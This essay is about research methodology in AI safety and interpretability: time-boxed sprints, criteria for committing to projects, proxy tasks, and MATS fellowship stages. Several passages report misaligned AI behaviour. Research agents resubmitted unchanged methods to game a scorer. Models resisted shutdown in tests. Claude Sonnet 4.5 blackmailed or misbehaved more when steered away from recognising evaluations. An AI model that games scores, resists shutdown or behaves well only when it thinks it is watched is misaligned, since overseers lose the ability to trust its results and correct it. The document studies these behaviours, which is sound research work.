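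One reason for Schulman's view is that a sound idea can produce no promising results because the researcher got a single detail wrong. Another idea then looks better, largely because its problems haven't appeared yet. When she tries it, the first results are usually disappointing too, and it needs the same sustained effort as the one she left.

Differences between the fields may explain part of the disagreement. In reinforcement learning, a badly chosen setting can prevent a model from learning anything, and finding this out may take a long training run. An interpretability researcher can often try another layer or another set of prompts within minutes. She can therefore rule out more trivial reasons for failure in two weeks, so she learns more from a lack of results. The intended readers' experience is a less convincing explanation, because Schulman was also writing for newcomers.

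Schulman describes a case from his doctoral work. He wanted a simulated robot to learn to run, and had settled on a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. DeepMind then published striking results on Atari games with a different method, Q-learning, and many researchers switched to it. Schulman had already explored Q-learning and concluded that it didn't suit his problem, so he kept working on policy gradient methods. That work produced the algorithms he is now best known for. A period of exploration should give a researcher this kind of comparison before they commit to a method.

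A time box partly protects against the behaviour he describes. A researcher who has committed to two weeks on one idea can write down an attractive new idea and consider it at the checkpoint. This doesn't help with ideas that need more than two weeks to show any results.

His rule of thumb is a useful check on the default. Looking back over several months, a researcher should see many small dead ends, but most of her time should have gone into projects that produced a paper, a post or something similar. If she spent much of it on projects she left half-finished for something newer, she should try harder to follow through.

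Working in sprints is compatible with this. In the calculation where one idea in five is good, the researcher completes a project every 16.25 weeks and spends 12 of those weeks on it, or about three-quarters of her time. With two-week trials and 12-week projects, that share stays above half if more than one trial in seven leads to a completed project. A learner who pivots after all thirteen sprints in half a year fails the check. She may be giving up too easily, her tests may be too weak, or she may need a better source of ideas.

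Schulman also kept a notebook with an entry for every day, and summarized the entries every week or two. Such a record makes it easier to notice several months of jumping between ideas, which is hard to see within a single week. He suggests reserving a fixed amount of time, perhaps a day a week, for something unrelated to the main project, though he hadn't tried this himself when he wrote the guide. Setting aside that time would let someone keep exploring without abandoning a long project.

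### Hard cases

If each training run takes four days, a two-week box has room for three runs in sequence, and the researcher can react to a result only twice. If the first run fails because of a mistake in the data, she can react only once. Google DeepMind accepts that work such as designing new model architectures needs a longer box because feedback is slower. The researcher can set the length based on the number of results she needs. If she needs six, the runs take 24 days in sequence, so she might choose four weeks before she begins and review the project after each run.

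She should first try to make the runs shorter. She can find many mistakes in the data with a 20-minute run on a few examples, and a smaller model may show the effect well enough. If she has the computing power, she can train four versions at once and get 12 results in two weeks, though she will still have only two chances to react. The two-hour rule makes no sense while she is waiting for a run, but she can use the time to study the outputs of the last one.

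If a bug takes up the first week of a two-week project, the researcher has tested the idea for only one week, so the absence of a result is weaker evidence than usual. She can reasonably use the one permitted extension, limited to the week she lost. If another bug takes up that week too, she should stop or find someone who knows the tools better, because she has learned that she can't yet test this idea in a reasonable amount of time.

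Before extending, she should check that the bug is really to blame. Most sprints lose some time to debugging, and a researcher reluctant to stop can always argue that a few days shouldn't count. In the post-mortem, she should ask why the bug took a week to find. Under Nanda's limits, two days without learning anything should have made her reconsider the project, and she could have asked for help then.

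A promising result on the last day creates the opposite temptation. After two discouraging weeks, the probe separates beginners from specialists almost perfectly. After so many attempts, this could be chance, so it doesn't justify a full project, but it would be foolish to discard the result just because the time is up. She can extend the box by a few days only to repeat the test on fresh data, and write down beforehand what result would make her continue. If the effect disappears, the project ends without another discussion. Next time, she could avoid the situation by reserving the last two days of the box for checking the results she has, with no new experiments.

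When an approach fails but the problem still matters, Google DeepMind recommends trying another approach to the same problem for two weeks, and says that this isn't giving up on hard problems. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did something similar on a project the team supervised. They wanted to stop a model from learning an unwanted pattern during fine-tuning without changing the training data, even though every training example contained the pattern. Several methods failed, including one that removed unwanted concepts from the weight updates. They eventually succeeded by removing those concepts from the activations during training. Because the task stayed the same throughout, they could tell that the last method worked better than the earlier ones.

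A series of such time boxes can also lead to the drift that time limits are meant to prevent. Steinhardt's habit of asking why an attempt failed can help a researcher decide whether to try again. A fourth approach may well succeed if the first three failed for unrelated reasons, but it will probably fail if they all failed because today's models don't show the behaviour clearly enough. In that case, the researcher should put the problem aside until better models exist. The DeepMind team suggests that people who go through several rounds of open exploration without confirming anything move to projects that start with a definite task.

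### What coding agents change

Coding agents are AI systems that write code, run it and fix its errors with little supervision. If they do most of the work in an experiment, a two-week time box might shrink to a few days. Two studies from 2026 gave agents entire research projects, and their results suggest that the time saved depends heavily on whether the agent has a numerical measure of how well it is doing.

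*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten problems, such as deception and flattery of the user, that already had public tests. For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and started again. Each run had a 48-hour time box and ended earlier if the scores stopped improving.

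The agents improved the scores on all ten problems. For each problem, their leading methods also beat the untrained model on another test that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

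Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison was uneven. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and partly reflects luck. A fairer reading is that 150 quick trials beat one careful proposal when a trial takes half an hour. In a separate comparison, 30 runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

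In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose questions without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when data in a table differ from what a model expects. They gave each question to an agent, also running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

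Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents did much worse at exploration. In trial runs, agents had committed to an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told them not to start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but it got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small datasets and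 weak tests. One reviewer objected that one agent had tried only a few signals inside a model before concluding that no useful signal existed.

Human researchers who follow their curiosity tend to explore for too long, so the usual time box sets a maximum. These agents made the error Schulman warns about, giving up on ideas they had barely tested, even with a minimum period. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A researcher who delegates a two-week trial to an agent and gets a negative answer the same evening should therefore ask how many versions the agent tried and whether its test could have detected the effect.

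The evidence comes from two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may explore better.

Even much faster agents can only shorten a sprint so far. Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day sprint writing and running experiments, and five working out what the results mean and what to do next. This is in line with Nanda's experience that the second kind of work often takes more than half of an interpretability project. If agents do the first part five times as fast, the sprint takes six days, and speeding up that part further can't bring it below five.

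Experiments that take little effort can also make results harder to judge. In the earlier example of 40 useless measurements on 50 answers, the best one typically got 32 or 33 right by chance. An agent that tries 400 will typically find one that gets 35 right, a score that a single useless measurement chosen in advance would reach about once in 300 attempts. The higher score looks more impressive but is no better as evidence. Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues observed exploited chance deliberately. The team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that the agents had resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score.

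Checking an agent's work takes time too. Nanda credits better language models with much of the marked improvement among the researchers he mentored, but he still recommends rewriting key experiments by hand before publication if AI wrote most of the code. Some errors will be harder to find than bugs. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that many alignment research tasks lack clear standards of success, and that humans and agents may overlook the same mistakes in them. People could then become confident in a wrong conclusion even if no agent tried to deceive them.

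So far, agents justify a shorter box mainly when a trusted test already exists and each trial is quick. For open questions, it seems better to keep the two weeks and use the time saved for retests, stronger comparisons and alternatives that the agent dismissed. Agents also do little to shorten a four-day training run. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with failures that appear only after a model has worked for days, since an agent can't try hundreds of ideas when each trial takes that long. They propose research on how to predict which experiments will succeed, when to stop one early, and which quick measurements reliably predict slow results.

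## What counts as a reason to commit to a full project

Promising early results are enough to justify another sprint. A full project takes several people months, so before starting one a researcher needs evidence that her finding is true and that it matters. Nanda treats these as separate requirements in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. An objective test protects researchers from fooling themselves, but a finding can pass it and still be useless. Neither Nanda nor his team offers data on which early results predict a good project, so the signals they recommend rest on experience and argument.

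### Learning something, then claiming something

A steady rate of learning is the weakest reason to commit to a full project. It shows that the tools work and that the experiments can answer the researcher's questions, but she may be learning mostly about her own code or about an oddity that interests nobody else. In *My Research Process*, Nanda asks for diverse information as well as plenty of it, because looking at a problem from many sides soon exposes false beliefs.

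A researcher can check whether she has reason to commit by spending an hour with her research log. She marks which entries concern the model and which concern the method, then looks for entries that explain earlier ones. Fourteen findings after two weeks are a poor sign if they are unrelated, but if one idea explains nine of them, she has the beginnings of a hypothesis.

A hypothesis is itself a signal to commit once it is precise enough to be disproved. "The model adapts to its users" is compatible with almost any result. A more precise version, which an afternoon's experiment could disprove, is that the activations at the end of a question reflect whether a specialist wrote it, even when the question contains no technical words.

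A precise claim can still be false, though, and people get attached to claims they have written down. Nanda advises against moving on to testing as soon as one plausible hypothesis appears. He thinks researchers who are still exploring should normally give most of their probability to explanations they haven't thought of yet. The researcher can list the anomalies her hypothesis doesn't explain, write down a more mundane alternative, and look for an experiment whose result would depend on which of the two is true. If she can't find one, her claim is less precise than it seemed.

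### Predicting what a change will do

How much a successful prediction is worth depends on how likely the same result was if the hypothesis is false. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds after = odds before × *P*(result if true) / *P*(result if false).

Suppose she gives her hypothesis a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and can test it with either of two experiments that each take about a day. In the first, she predicts that her probe will work on a new subject. She puts the chance of that at 90 per cent if her hypothesis is right and 60 per cent if it is wrong, since specialists use technical words in every subject. Success multiplies her odds by 90/60, from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27 per cent. In the second, she predicts that the probe will work on questions without technical words, and puts the chance at 90 per cent if she is right and 10 per cent if she is wrong.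 Success then multiplies her original odds by 9, to 2.25, which is a probability of 69 per cent.

Predictions about interventions are especially useful. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, but if changing the activations changes the behaviour as the researcher predicted, the information probably plays some part in it. Google DeepMind gives an example from its own earlier work. If a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does.

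The team wants the outcome stated in terms that don't depend on interpretability. "This feature is causally meaningful and seems to represent awareness of being tested" is weak evidence. "Adding this vector makes the model blackmail people more often" is stronger, because someone who doubts that features mean anything can still measure how often the model blackmails people.

An intervention can give misleading results by breaking the model. Nanda warns newcomers with the example of a method for making models forget chosen knowledge. Its inventors credited a meaningful steering vector until other researchers found that a large enough random vector worked just as well. Researchers can check for this by repeating the experiment with several random vectors of the same size and reading the outputs to see whether they still make sense.

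### Simple baselines and sceptical colleagues

A baseline is the crude method a sceptic would try first. Some results look convincing only because nobody has compared them with one. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular versions produced much the same pictures for a trained network as for one with random weights, which had learned nothing.

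A method can also beat a baseline just because the researcher spent a week tuning it and only twenty minutes tuning the baseline. To guard against this, she can give a colleague half a day to try to beat her method using only a better prompt. If her method has several parts, she can remove them one at a time to see whether each one helps, since even the part she is proud of may contribute nothing.

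How much a baseline matters depends on whether a project contributes methodology or understanding. The Google DeepMind team considers comparison with simpler methods crucial for methodology, while a non-trivial prediction may be enough for understanding. But the team thinks interpretability contributes to safety mostly through methodology, because facts about today's models may not hold for later ones. If so, most interpretability projects aimed at safety need the comparison.

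Persuading someone outside the project provides a different kind of evidence. In *My Research Process*, Nanda says that he often dismisses a paper because he sees a simple, boring explanation that its authors didn't test. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because of insufficient scepticism. Hearing the boring explanation from a colleague in week two wastes much less work than hearing it from a reviewer in month seven.

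The outsider's approval is weaker evidence if the researcher chose everything the outsider saw. People are also polite, and they share the field's enthusiasms, as when many well-informed people thought sparse autoencoders deserved a great deal of effort. The researcher can learn more by handing over twenty randomly drawn outputs before she explains her idea, and asking for the most mundane explanation that fits them. If a day of testing doesn't rule that explanation out, she isn't ready to commit.

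### Proxy tasks

The real goal of alignment research, which Google DeepMind calls the North Star, usually concerns models that don't exist yet, so researchers can't directly test progress towards it. They can instead work on a proxy task, which is an objective task they can try on today's models and where success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, one proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so.

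The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make researchers believe they had made progress on the real goal. Researchers can apply this test before doing any work by imagining that the task has gone perfectly and asking how their views would change. If their views would not change, they need a different task.

The task can test understanding directly and need not be a benchmark. In the auditing game, for example, players have to discover a model's objective. Tasks like this partly answer the objection that proxy tasks draw effort away from understanding. If a project aims to explain something, its task can be to test a falsifiable prediction. That prediction needs no separate connection to safety if the explanation is relevant to the real goal.

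In exploratory projects, the DeepMind team is happy for researchers to choose the task after they have found something. Researchers can't know in advance what there will be to test. But they might choose a task on which they have already seen a success. Choosing the task late does no harm as long as they haven't yet seen the result, so they should run it on fresh data.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin did a project of this kind at MATS under the team's supervision. They wanted to know what a model learns when its developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model by measuring how much their predictions of each next word differed. Most of the time the predictions were nearly the same. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model abandons a line of thought. When the researchers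 supplied the "Wait" and let the base model continue, it backtracked fairly well.

This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but timed it poorly. The researchers then built a hybrid to recover as much of the reasoning model's performance as possible while using that model as little as possible. The base model generated the text, and the reasoning model was used only to determine when a steering vector should make the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The task made sense only after the researchers had noticed the pattern, but the hybrid could still have failed.

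While studying why models invent facts, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, also at MATS, came across features that seemed to be active only when the model could recall something about the person or thing in the prompt, and others that were active only when it couldn't. Steering with these features made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have responded that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know to easy questions.

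Many vectors will disturb a model enough to change how often it says "I don't know", so such a change is weaker evidence than it may seem. The DeepMind team finds the result interesting because the researchers weren't looking for features related to refusing or inventing answers when they found these. The effect on both was therefore a surprise. A researcher who had searched for vectors that change refusals would have learned much less from the same results.

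Proxy tasks go wrong when people optimise for them, because a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). The team's example is a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception altogether. The team therefore recommends regularly asking how a method could do well on the task without serving the goal, and testing the method on a different kind of data. If the task no longer tracks the goal, researchers should change it.

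Even tasks the team admires have this problem. In the auditing game, the players received a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some winning strategies were clever searches through the documents. Such searches might not work on a model whose hidden goal arose by accident. For some research goals, no decent proxy exists yet. Future models may reason in vectors instead of words, and the team considers detecting deception in such reasoning extremely important, but it would rather wait than study a guess at what those models will look like.

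In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman objects that calls for concrete tasks leave too much unspecified. In her example, an auditor uses an explanation drawn from a sparse autoencoder to judge whether developers trained a model on toxic comments. Hullman wants researchers to specify the possible states of the world, the actions available to the auditor, everything the auditor sees, and how each answer scores. They can then calculate how well an ideal reasoner would score with the same information as the auditor (the ceiling) and knowing only how common toxic training is (the floor).

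Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 50 per cent and the ceiling is 54. An explanation can then improve the score by at most four points, so a disappointing result is little evidence against the method. If the ceiling is 95 per cent, the same result is strong evidence against it. DeepMind's criterion is whether success would matter, while Hullman's is whether the score can distinguish a good method from a bad one. A task can meet either criterion without meeting the other. Researchers rarely know the true relation between the evidence and the answer, which they need to calculate the exact ceiling, but a rough bound is often enough to rule out a hopeless task.

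### Where to start exploring

Proxy tasks are easier to find in some settings than in others. Google DeepMind wants exploration to begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks worth studying from several points of view and doesn't depend on a single theory of how AI might go wrong. Ideally, the setting also resembles future systems in some important way. Its examples include the reasoning of current models, deception by deployed models, and the changes fine-tuning makes.

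The explorer can't choose what she finds, so she should look where most findings would be worth having. In the earlier calculation, this raises the share of good ideas before any trial begins. The team also prefers settings that few people have studied, because the easy discoveries are still there.

Toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave don't qualify as robustly useful settings, though the team admits that this notion is fuzzy and subjective. The team thinks an explorer could too easily spend her time on quirks that exist nowhere else. Good projects can begin with these models, but they need a convincing goal and proxy task from the start. One large advantage of artificial models is that the researcher knows the right answer because she put it there, whereas in a natural setting she may never find out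 whether her explanation was correct.

Researchers need a goal as well as a good setting. The team read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro, where anything the model picked up during that training ought to be visible, but found the work much less productive until it had a goal. It then looked for strange behaviour in general and for signs that the model knew it was being tested. It found some of both, including the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". The team often recommends that less experienced researchers compromise by choosing a provisional task, working on it for a few days, and changing it if they learn something better.

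### Scores and examples that flatter

Excitement is a poor reason to commit, as Nanda's argument about true and exciting results implies. Selected examples are more dangerous because they look like evidence. After two weeks, any researcher has a few outputs that illustrate her idea well, and she remembers those. In *My Research Process*, Nanda accepts single cases during exploration but wants random samples once a researcher is testing a claim, unless the claim is only that something exists, in which case one good example is enough. A researcher can draw thirty random cases and read them in an hour or two.

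A rising score can mislead a team for months, and DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders is the best-documented case. A sparse autoencoder's copy of an activation is never exact. To measure what is lost, researchers can put the copies back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text. Using more dictionary entries makes the copy more accurate but less readable, so they compare methods at the same number of entries.

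The team found designs that did better on this measure. It also passed some basic checks, such as showing that nothing broke on very large models. But Google DeepMind considered a perfect copy unrealistic and didn't know how small the error had to be for activations to become readable. Nanda describes the metrics as "pretty mediocre".

The team made progress when it asked what people could do with sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Attempts to use sparse autoencoders to make models forget things also went poorly. But they did well at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as the features for known and unknown people that Obeso and Ferrando found. In Nanda's summary, sparse autoencoders are good when you don't know what is happening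 inside a model, but work less well than simple probes and steering vectors when you already know which concept you want.

Because of these results, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them useful. It doubts it could have reached that conclusion with any confidence from the original scores.

This account was given in hindsight by people arguing for a new approach. Some of the early work was probably necessary, since a technique has to run on a large model before anyone can test it there. But once a team has a working autoencoder, fitting a classifier to its features and testing it on unfamiliar data takes days. Applying the criterion for a good proxy task would also have revealed the problem early, because cutting the error by a fifth would not have made the team any surer that it could read an arbitrary activation.

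### When a good result is a reason to stop

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a brief investigation into why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in a test. The resistance ended when the team made the prompt clearer. The team stopped there because it had a harmless explanation for behaviour that looked misaligned, which was confusion between two instructions.

The work had most of the signals that favor a full project: a precise hypothesis, a successful prediction about an intervention, and a task with an obvious link to the real goal. No full project followed because these results had already answered the question. A researcher who always continues after strong results could have spent months locating the same confusion in the activations.

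The answer covered one model in one environment, which Palisade Research had introduced. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes increasingly firm prompts, the last of which puts shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Google DeepMind notes that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's own clarified prompt. It suspects that they treat the script as a coding puzzle, but it can't inspect them.

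Palisade's larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The results varied widely between models and depended on the wording and placement of the instruction. Oddly, the models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models may well be evidence against widespread resistance.

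The question of whether and why models in general resist shutdown could therefore support a full project, and Palisade carried one out. DeepMind was right to stop given the question it had asked. The setup also took few enough resources that others could examine it. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week sprint by a participant who set out to replicate it and check the competing explanations.

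### Lindsey's objection to testing early

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with looser rules. According to Google DeepMind, the team takes an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever comes to mind until it understands it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but of little help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

The team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why. It began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. The model blackmailed people more often, which nobody would have chosen as a target. If the team had searched for vectors that increase blackmail, it would have found some even if the model's awareness of tests had nothing to do with it. Scoring vectors by how well they suppressed the model's remarks about being tested would have been safer but not enough. Several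 vectors eliminated the remarks without producing any blackmail, so the team had to keep exploring to see what distinguished them.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a thorough final validation. Researchers gave the model 100 invented situations that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model said it might be being tested in more than 80 per cent of them and misbehaved in none. The researchers then subtracted each of fourteen directions from the activations. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that announces a fictional scenario and one that announces a real one. Each subtraction made the model less likely to say it might be being tested. Some also made it misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8 or 9 per cent, and most rates were either zero or between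 1 and 5 per cent.

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random features of the same size. These reduced the remarks less and produced no misbehaviour, so it is unlikely that just any change of that size would have had the same effect.

The well-known 8 per cent figure is therefore the highest of fourteen results, so it probably overstates the effect that vector would have in new situations. The effect also varied with the test. Steering produced only one or a few cases of misbehaviour in a set of 50 situations about sabotaging research, and none in a set about financial crime. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It also notes that the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original 100 situations without any steering.

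The vectors might contain something about good behaviour as well as about tests, in which case subtracting them would itself cause misbehaviour rather than reveal it. Anthropic considers this unlikely but can't exclude it. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without making the model incoherent. If those effects included misbehaviour, they were to some extent optimising for the misbehaviour rate, which they wanted to leave untouched.

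Artificial models can help with the first doubt. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project at MATS with models that Hua and his colleagues trained to act differently under test. They know how such a model should behave when it believes nobody is testing it, so they can see whether steering reveals that behaviour or produces something new. The underlying question is still relevant. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 significantly more often mentions being tested than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

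DeepMind sees two advantages in Lindsey's group: early access to new models and their training transcripts, and good judgment about which threads to follow. A researcher can easily check whether she has the first. If anyone could have downloaded her model a year ago, she doesn't. Judgment is harder to assess in herself, but she can look at her last few projects and count how often a thread she followed on instinct led to a result that other people used. If she has no such record, she has little reason to exempt herself from the rules.

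Lindsey's practice is a stronger argument against choosing a proxy task early than against having one at all. His team still ran controls and tried several sets of situations before drawing conclusions. DeepMind lets explorers wait until the end of the time box to choose the task, so he and DeepMind differ mainly over how long researchers can explore before they have to choose a test.

### A checkpoint after two weeks

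Suppose the researcher who studies beginners and specialists has finished her sprint. She hypothesizes that the model infers how much a writer knows and doesn't just react to technical vocabulary. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Test | Her result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on subjects left out of the fitting (400 questions) | 344 right | 324 right for a word counter |
| Probe on plainly worded questions from a new source (100) | 71 right | 52 right for a word counter |
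| Adding the probe's direction (50 answers) | 34 more advanced | 27 with a random vector; 48 with one added sentence in the prompt |

A researcher's log has fourteen findings, and her hypothesis explains nine of them. But the entries from the last four days are all about which layer of the model gives the best probe, so she is still learning, but increasingly about her own method.

The first row is the least informative, since a program that counts technical words gets 81 per cent, though it pleased her most because 86 per cent looks impressive. The second row is much better evidence. She had predicted that the probe would work without technical words, whereas the main rival explanation implied that it would fail. Guessing would get about 50 right and would be very unlikely to get 71.

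The result of the intervention is inconclusive. A grader who didn't know which answers she had steered judged 34 of 50 more advanced than the originals, against 27 for the random vector. A gap that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in seven. Telling the model that its user is a specialist worked in 48 cases. Since prompting works better, her vector isn't a useful way to change explanations, and any full project would have to contribute understanding.

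The researcher shows a colleague 20 random questions with the probe's outputs. The colleague suspects that the probe is only picking up on specialists' narrower questions. The researcher spends half a day testing this with 40 questions, each written in two versions that differ only in a passing remark about the writer's job. The probe's score is higher for the specialist's version in 31 of the 40 pairs, against the 20 she would expect by chance. The colleague is persuaded that the model picks up something about the writer, but asks why anyone should care.

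She has no good answer yet. A model that adapts its explanations to the reader is doing what people want. The finding would matter more if models treated some users worse because of an undisclosed guess about them. One possible proxy task is to predict from the activations at the end of a question whether the model will leave out a safety warning. Success would make her somewhat more confident that researchers could detect such treatment in future models, though those models, unlike today's, might have a reason to hide their guesses.

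So she has a finding that is probably true and no evidence that it matters. That justifies using her one extension, but not a full project. She allows herself a week and 300 new questions about medicines and electrical repairs.

On the first day, she asks the model each question twice to see whether she can learn anything from the task. Suppose the model includes the warning in 70 per cent of answers and makes the same choice both times for 90 per cent of the questions. Always guessing "warning" would then be right 70 per cent of the time. Because the model is sometimes inconsistent, predictions from the question alone can be right at most about 95 per cent of the time, which is still well above 70. If that limit had been 75 per cent, she would have looked for another task.

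Before running the probe, she writes down that she will propose a full project if the probe predicts at least 80 per cent of the answers correctly and the word counter predicts fewer than 75 per cent. If the probe gets 72 per cent, she will write up the plainly worded questions as a short post and start on another idea the following Monday.

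## How fellowship programmes build the stages into their calendars

Checkpoints are harder to ignore in a fellowship than when working alone, because the organisers publish the dates before anyone applies and the next stage has a limited number of places. MATS, for example, is a mentorship programme divided into streams, each led by one or more mentors who set their own rules. Nanda supervises newcomers in one stream, which follows nearly the same steps as his training plan.

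### From a 12-hour task to a 12-week project

In the round that opened in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, researching an interpretability problem of their choice and to send him a write-up. They could take two more hours for a summary, and general study beforehand didn't count toward the limit. He said his ideal application teaches him something new, which usually means finding a hypothesis, gathering evidence for and against it, and explaining the result clearly. He also strongly recommended using language models for the work, though MATS may disqualify people who let a model write their answers in its general application.

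About 32 people then got places in a paid online phase from 29 September to 31 October. For the first three weeks they worked part-time, reading papers, learning techniques and trying out projects together for a few days at a time. For the last two weeks they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint. About eight of them, chosen largely for their work in the sprint, could go on to a 12-week research phase in Berkeley that began in January 2026. There each pair works towards a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. Participants often stay for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper, and some write a second.

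Each stage takes several times as much work as the one before. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a stipend of $4,200 for the five-week stage, prorated from $14,400 for the full 12-week programme, which implies about three and a half weeks of full-time work. A participant who completes all three stages therefore works about 12 hours in the first, 140 in the second and 480 in the third.

In total, though, participants spend more time in the middle stage than in the last. Thirty-two people working three and a half weeks each do 112 weeks of work, while eight people in a 12-week research phase do 96. The arrangement saves Nanda time because he supervises four pairs instead of sixteen. It is worthwhile for the participants as a group only if the 24 who go no further also benefit. Nanda says he designed the phase with them in mind, and that the median participant rates it at 1.5 to 2.5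 times the value of what they would otherwise have done. People tend to rate their past choices favourably, so this figure is probably somewhat high. He also warns applicants that some people find the competition very stressful.

In winter 2023–24 the stream had the same outline but a fuller timetable. Nanda accepted 30 people, and 10 of them went on to the research phase. During the first three weeks he lectured, did research live in front of the group and ran brainstorming sessions on open problems, and the trainees met to discuss four well-known papers. By 2025 he was telling applicants to expect little structure and to decide for themselves how to spend their time. Money was tighter in the earlier round, when 24 trainees received a stipend of $4,800 and 15 others took part without one. The pairs he accepted in that round continued their sprint projects in the research phase, which later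 pairs have not always done.

The summer 2026 round kept the format. DMANET's notice lists about 32 places for exploration, from 2 February to 6 March, and about eight for research, from 1 June to 21 August. The gap between the two phases is 12 weeks, up from nine in the previous round. A pair that wants to continue with its idea has plenty of time to reconsider, and may find in June that the newest models behave differently from the ones it studied in February.

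### The extension, and the plan written halfway

Most MATS streams have no sprint of this kind. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and the formal decision on whether to continue comes at the end, when participants can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, roughly 80 per cent of those who applied for an extension in recent cohorts got one.

The extension for the winter 2023–24 cohort was shorter, at just under four months (1 April to 25 July 2024). Fifty of the 63 participants applied, and MATS accepted 36 (72 per cent), with two applications still pending. MATS considered whether the mentor endorsed the applicant, how well the written research plan had scored, and whether the applicant had found funding elsewhere. That funding usually came from one of two grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, so applicants also had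 to convince a funder outside MATS that the work was worth paying for.

Four in five applicants are accepted, so continuing is the normal outcome, whereas Nanda tells learners to pivot by default. The high rate makes sense if participants have already dropped their weak ideas during the main programme, or if those with failing projects don't apply. But such a lenient gate can't do much to test projects.

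The research plan came earlier, halfway through the main programme, when participants had been working for about five weeks and could draw on real results. Every participant had to describe a risk from AI, explain how research might reduce it, and propose a project with specific steps for doing so. They also had to explain why their results would matter, which a successful experiment doesn't show on its own. Ten former participants graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. MATS also had a practical motive, since many participants reused parts of the plan in grant applications.

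The grades were a poor guide to how people did. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, part of an unsigned May 2026 analysis of MATS's data, compares the grades with mentors' ratings of the same people in three successive cohorts and finds rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. (SRP and FRP are two versions of the research plan.) The grades' correlation with later publications was close to zero in all three cohorts. The analysis treats the drop in correlation with mentors' ratings as real. But each cohort had only 70 to 100 people with both scores, so the three values are consistent with the same weak correlation throughout, and even 0.23 could just about be chance.

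Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the same analysis, reports that mentors score four separate qualities but that the scores mostly reflect one overall impression. It recommends keeping the plan because writing it is useful, but no longer reading much into the grade. That seems right, since a participant who can't explain in week five why her project matters has learned something useful regardless of how a grader rates her answer.

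### Choosing the people first

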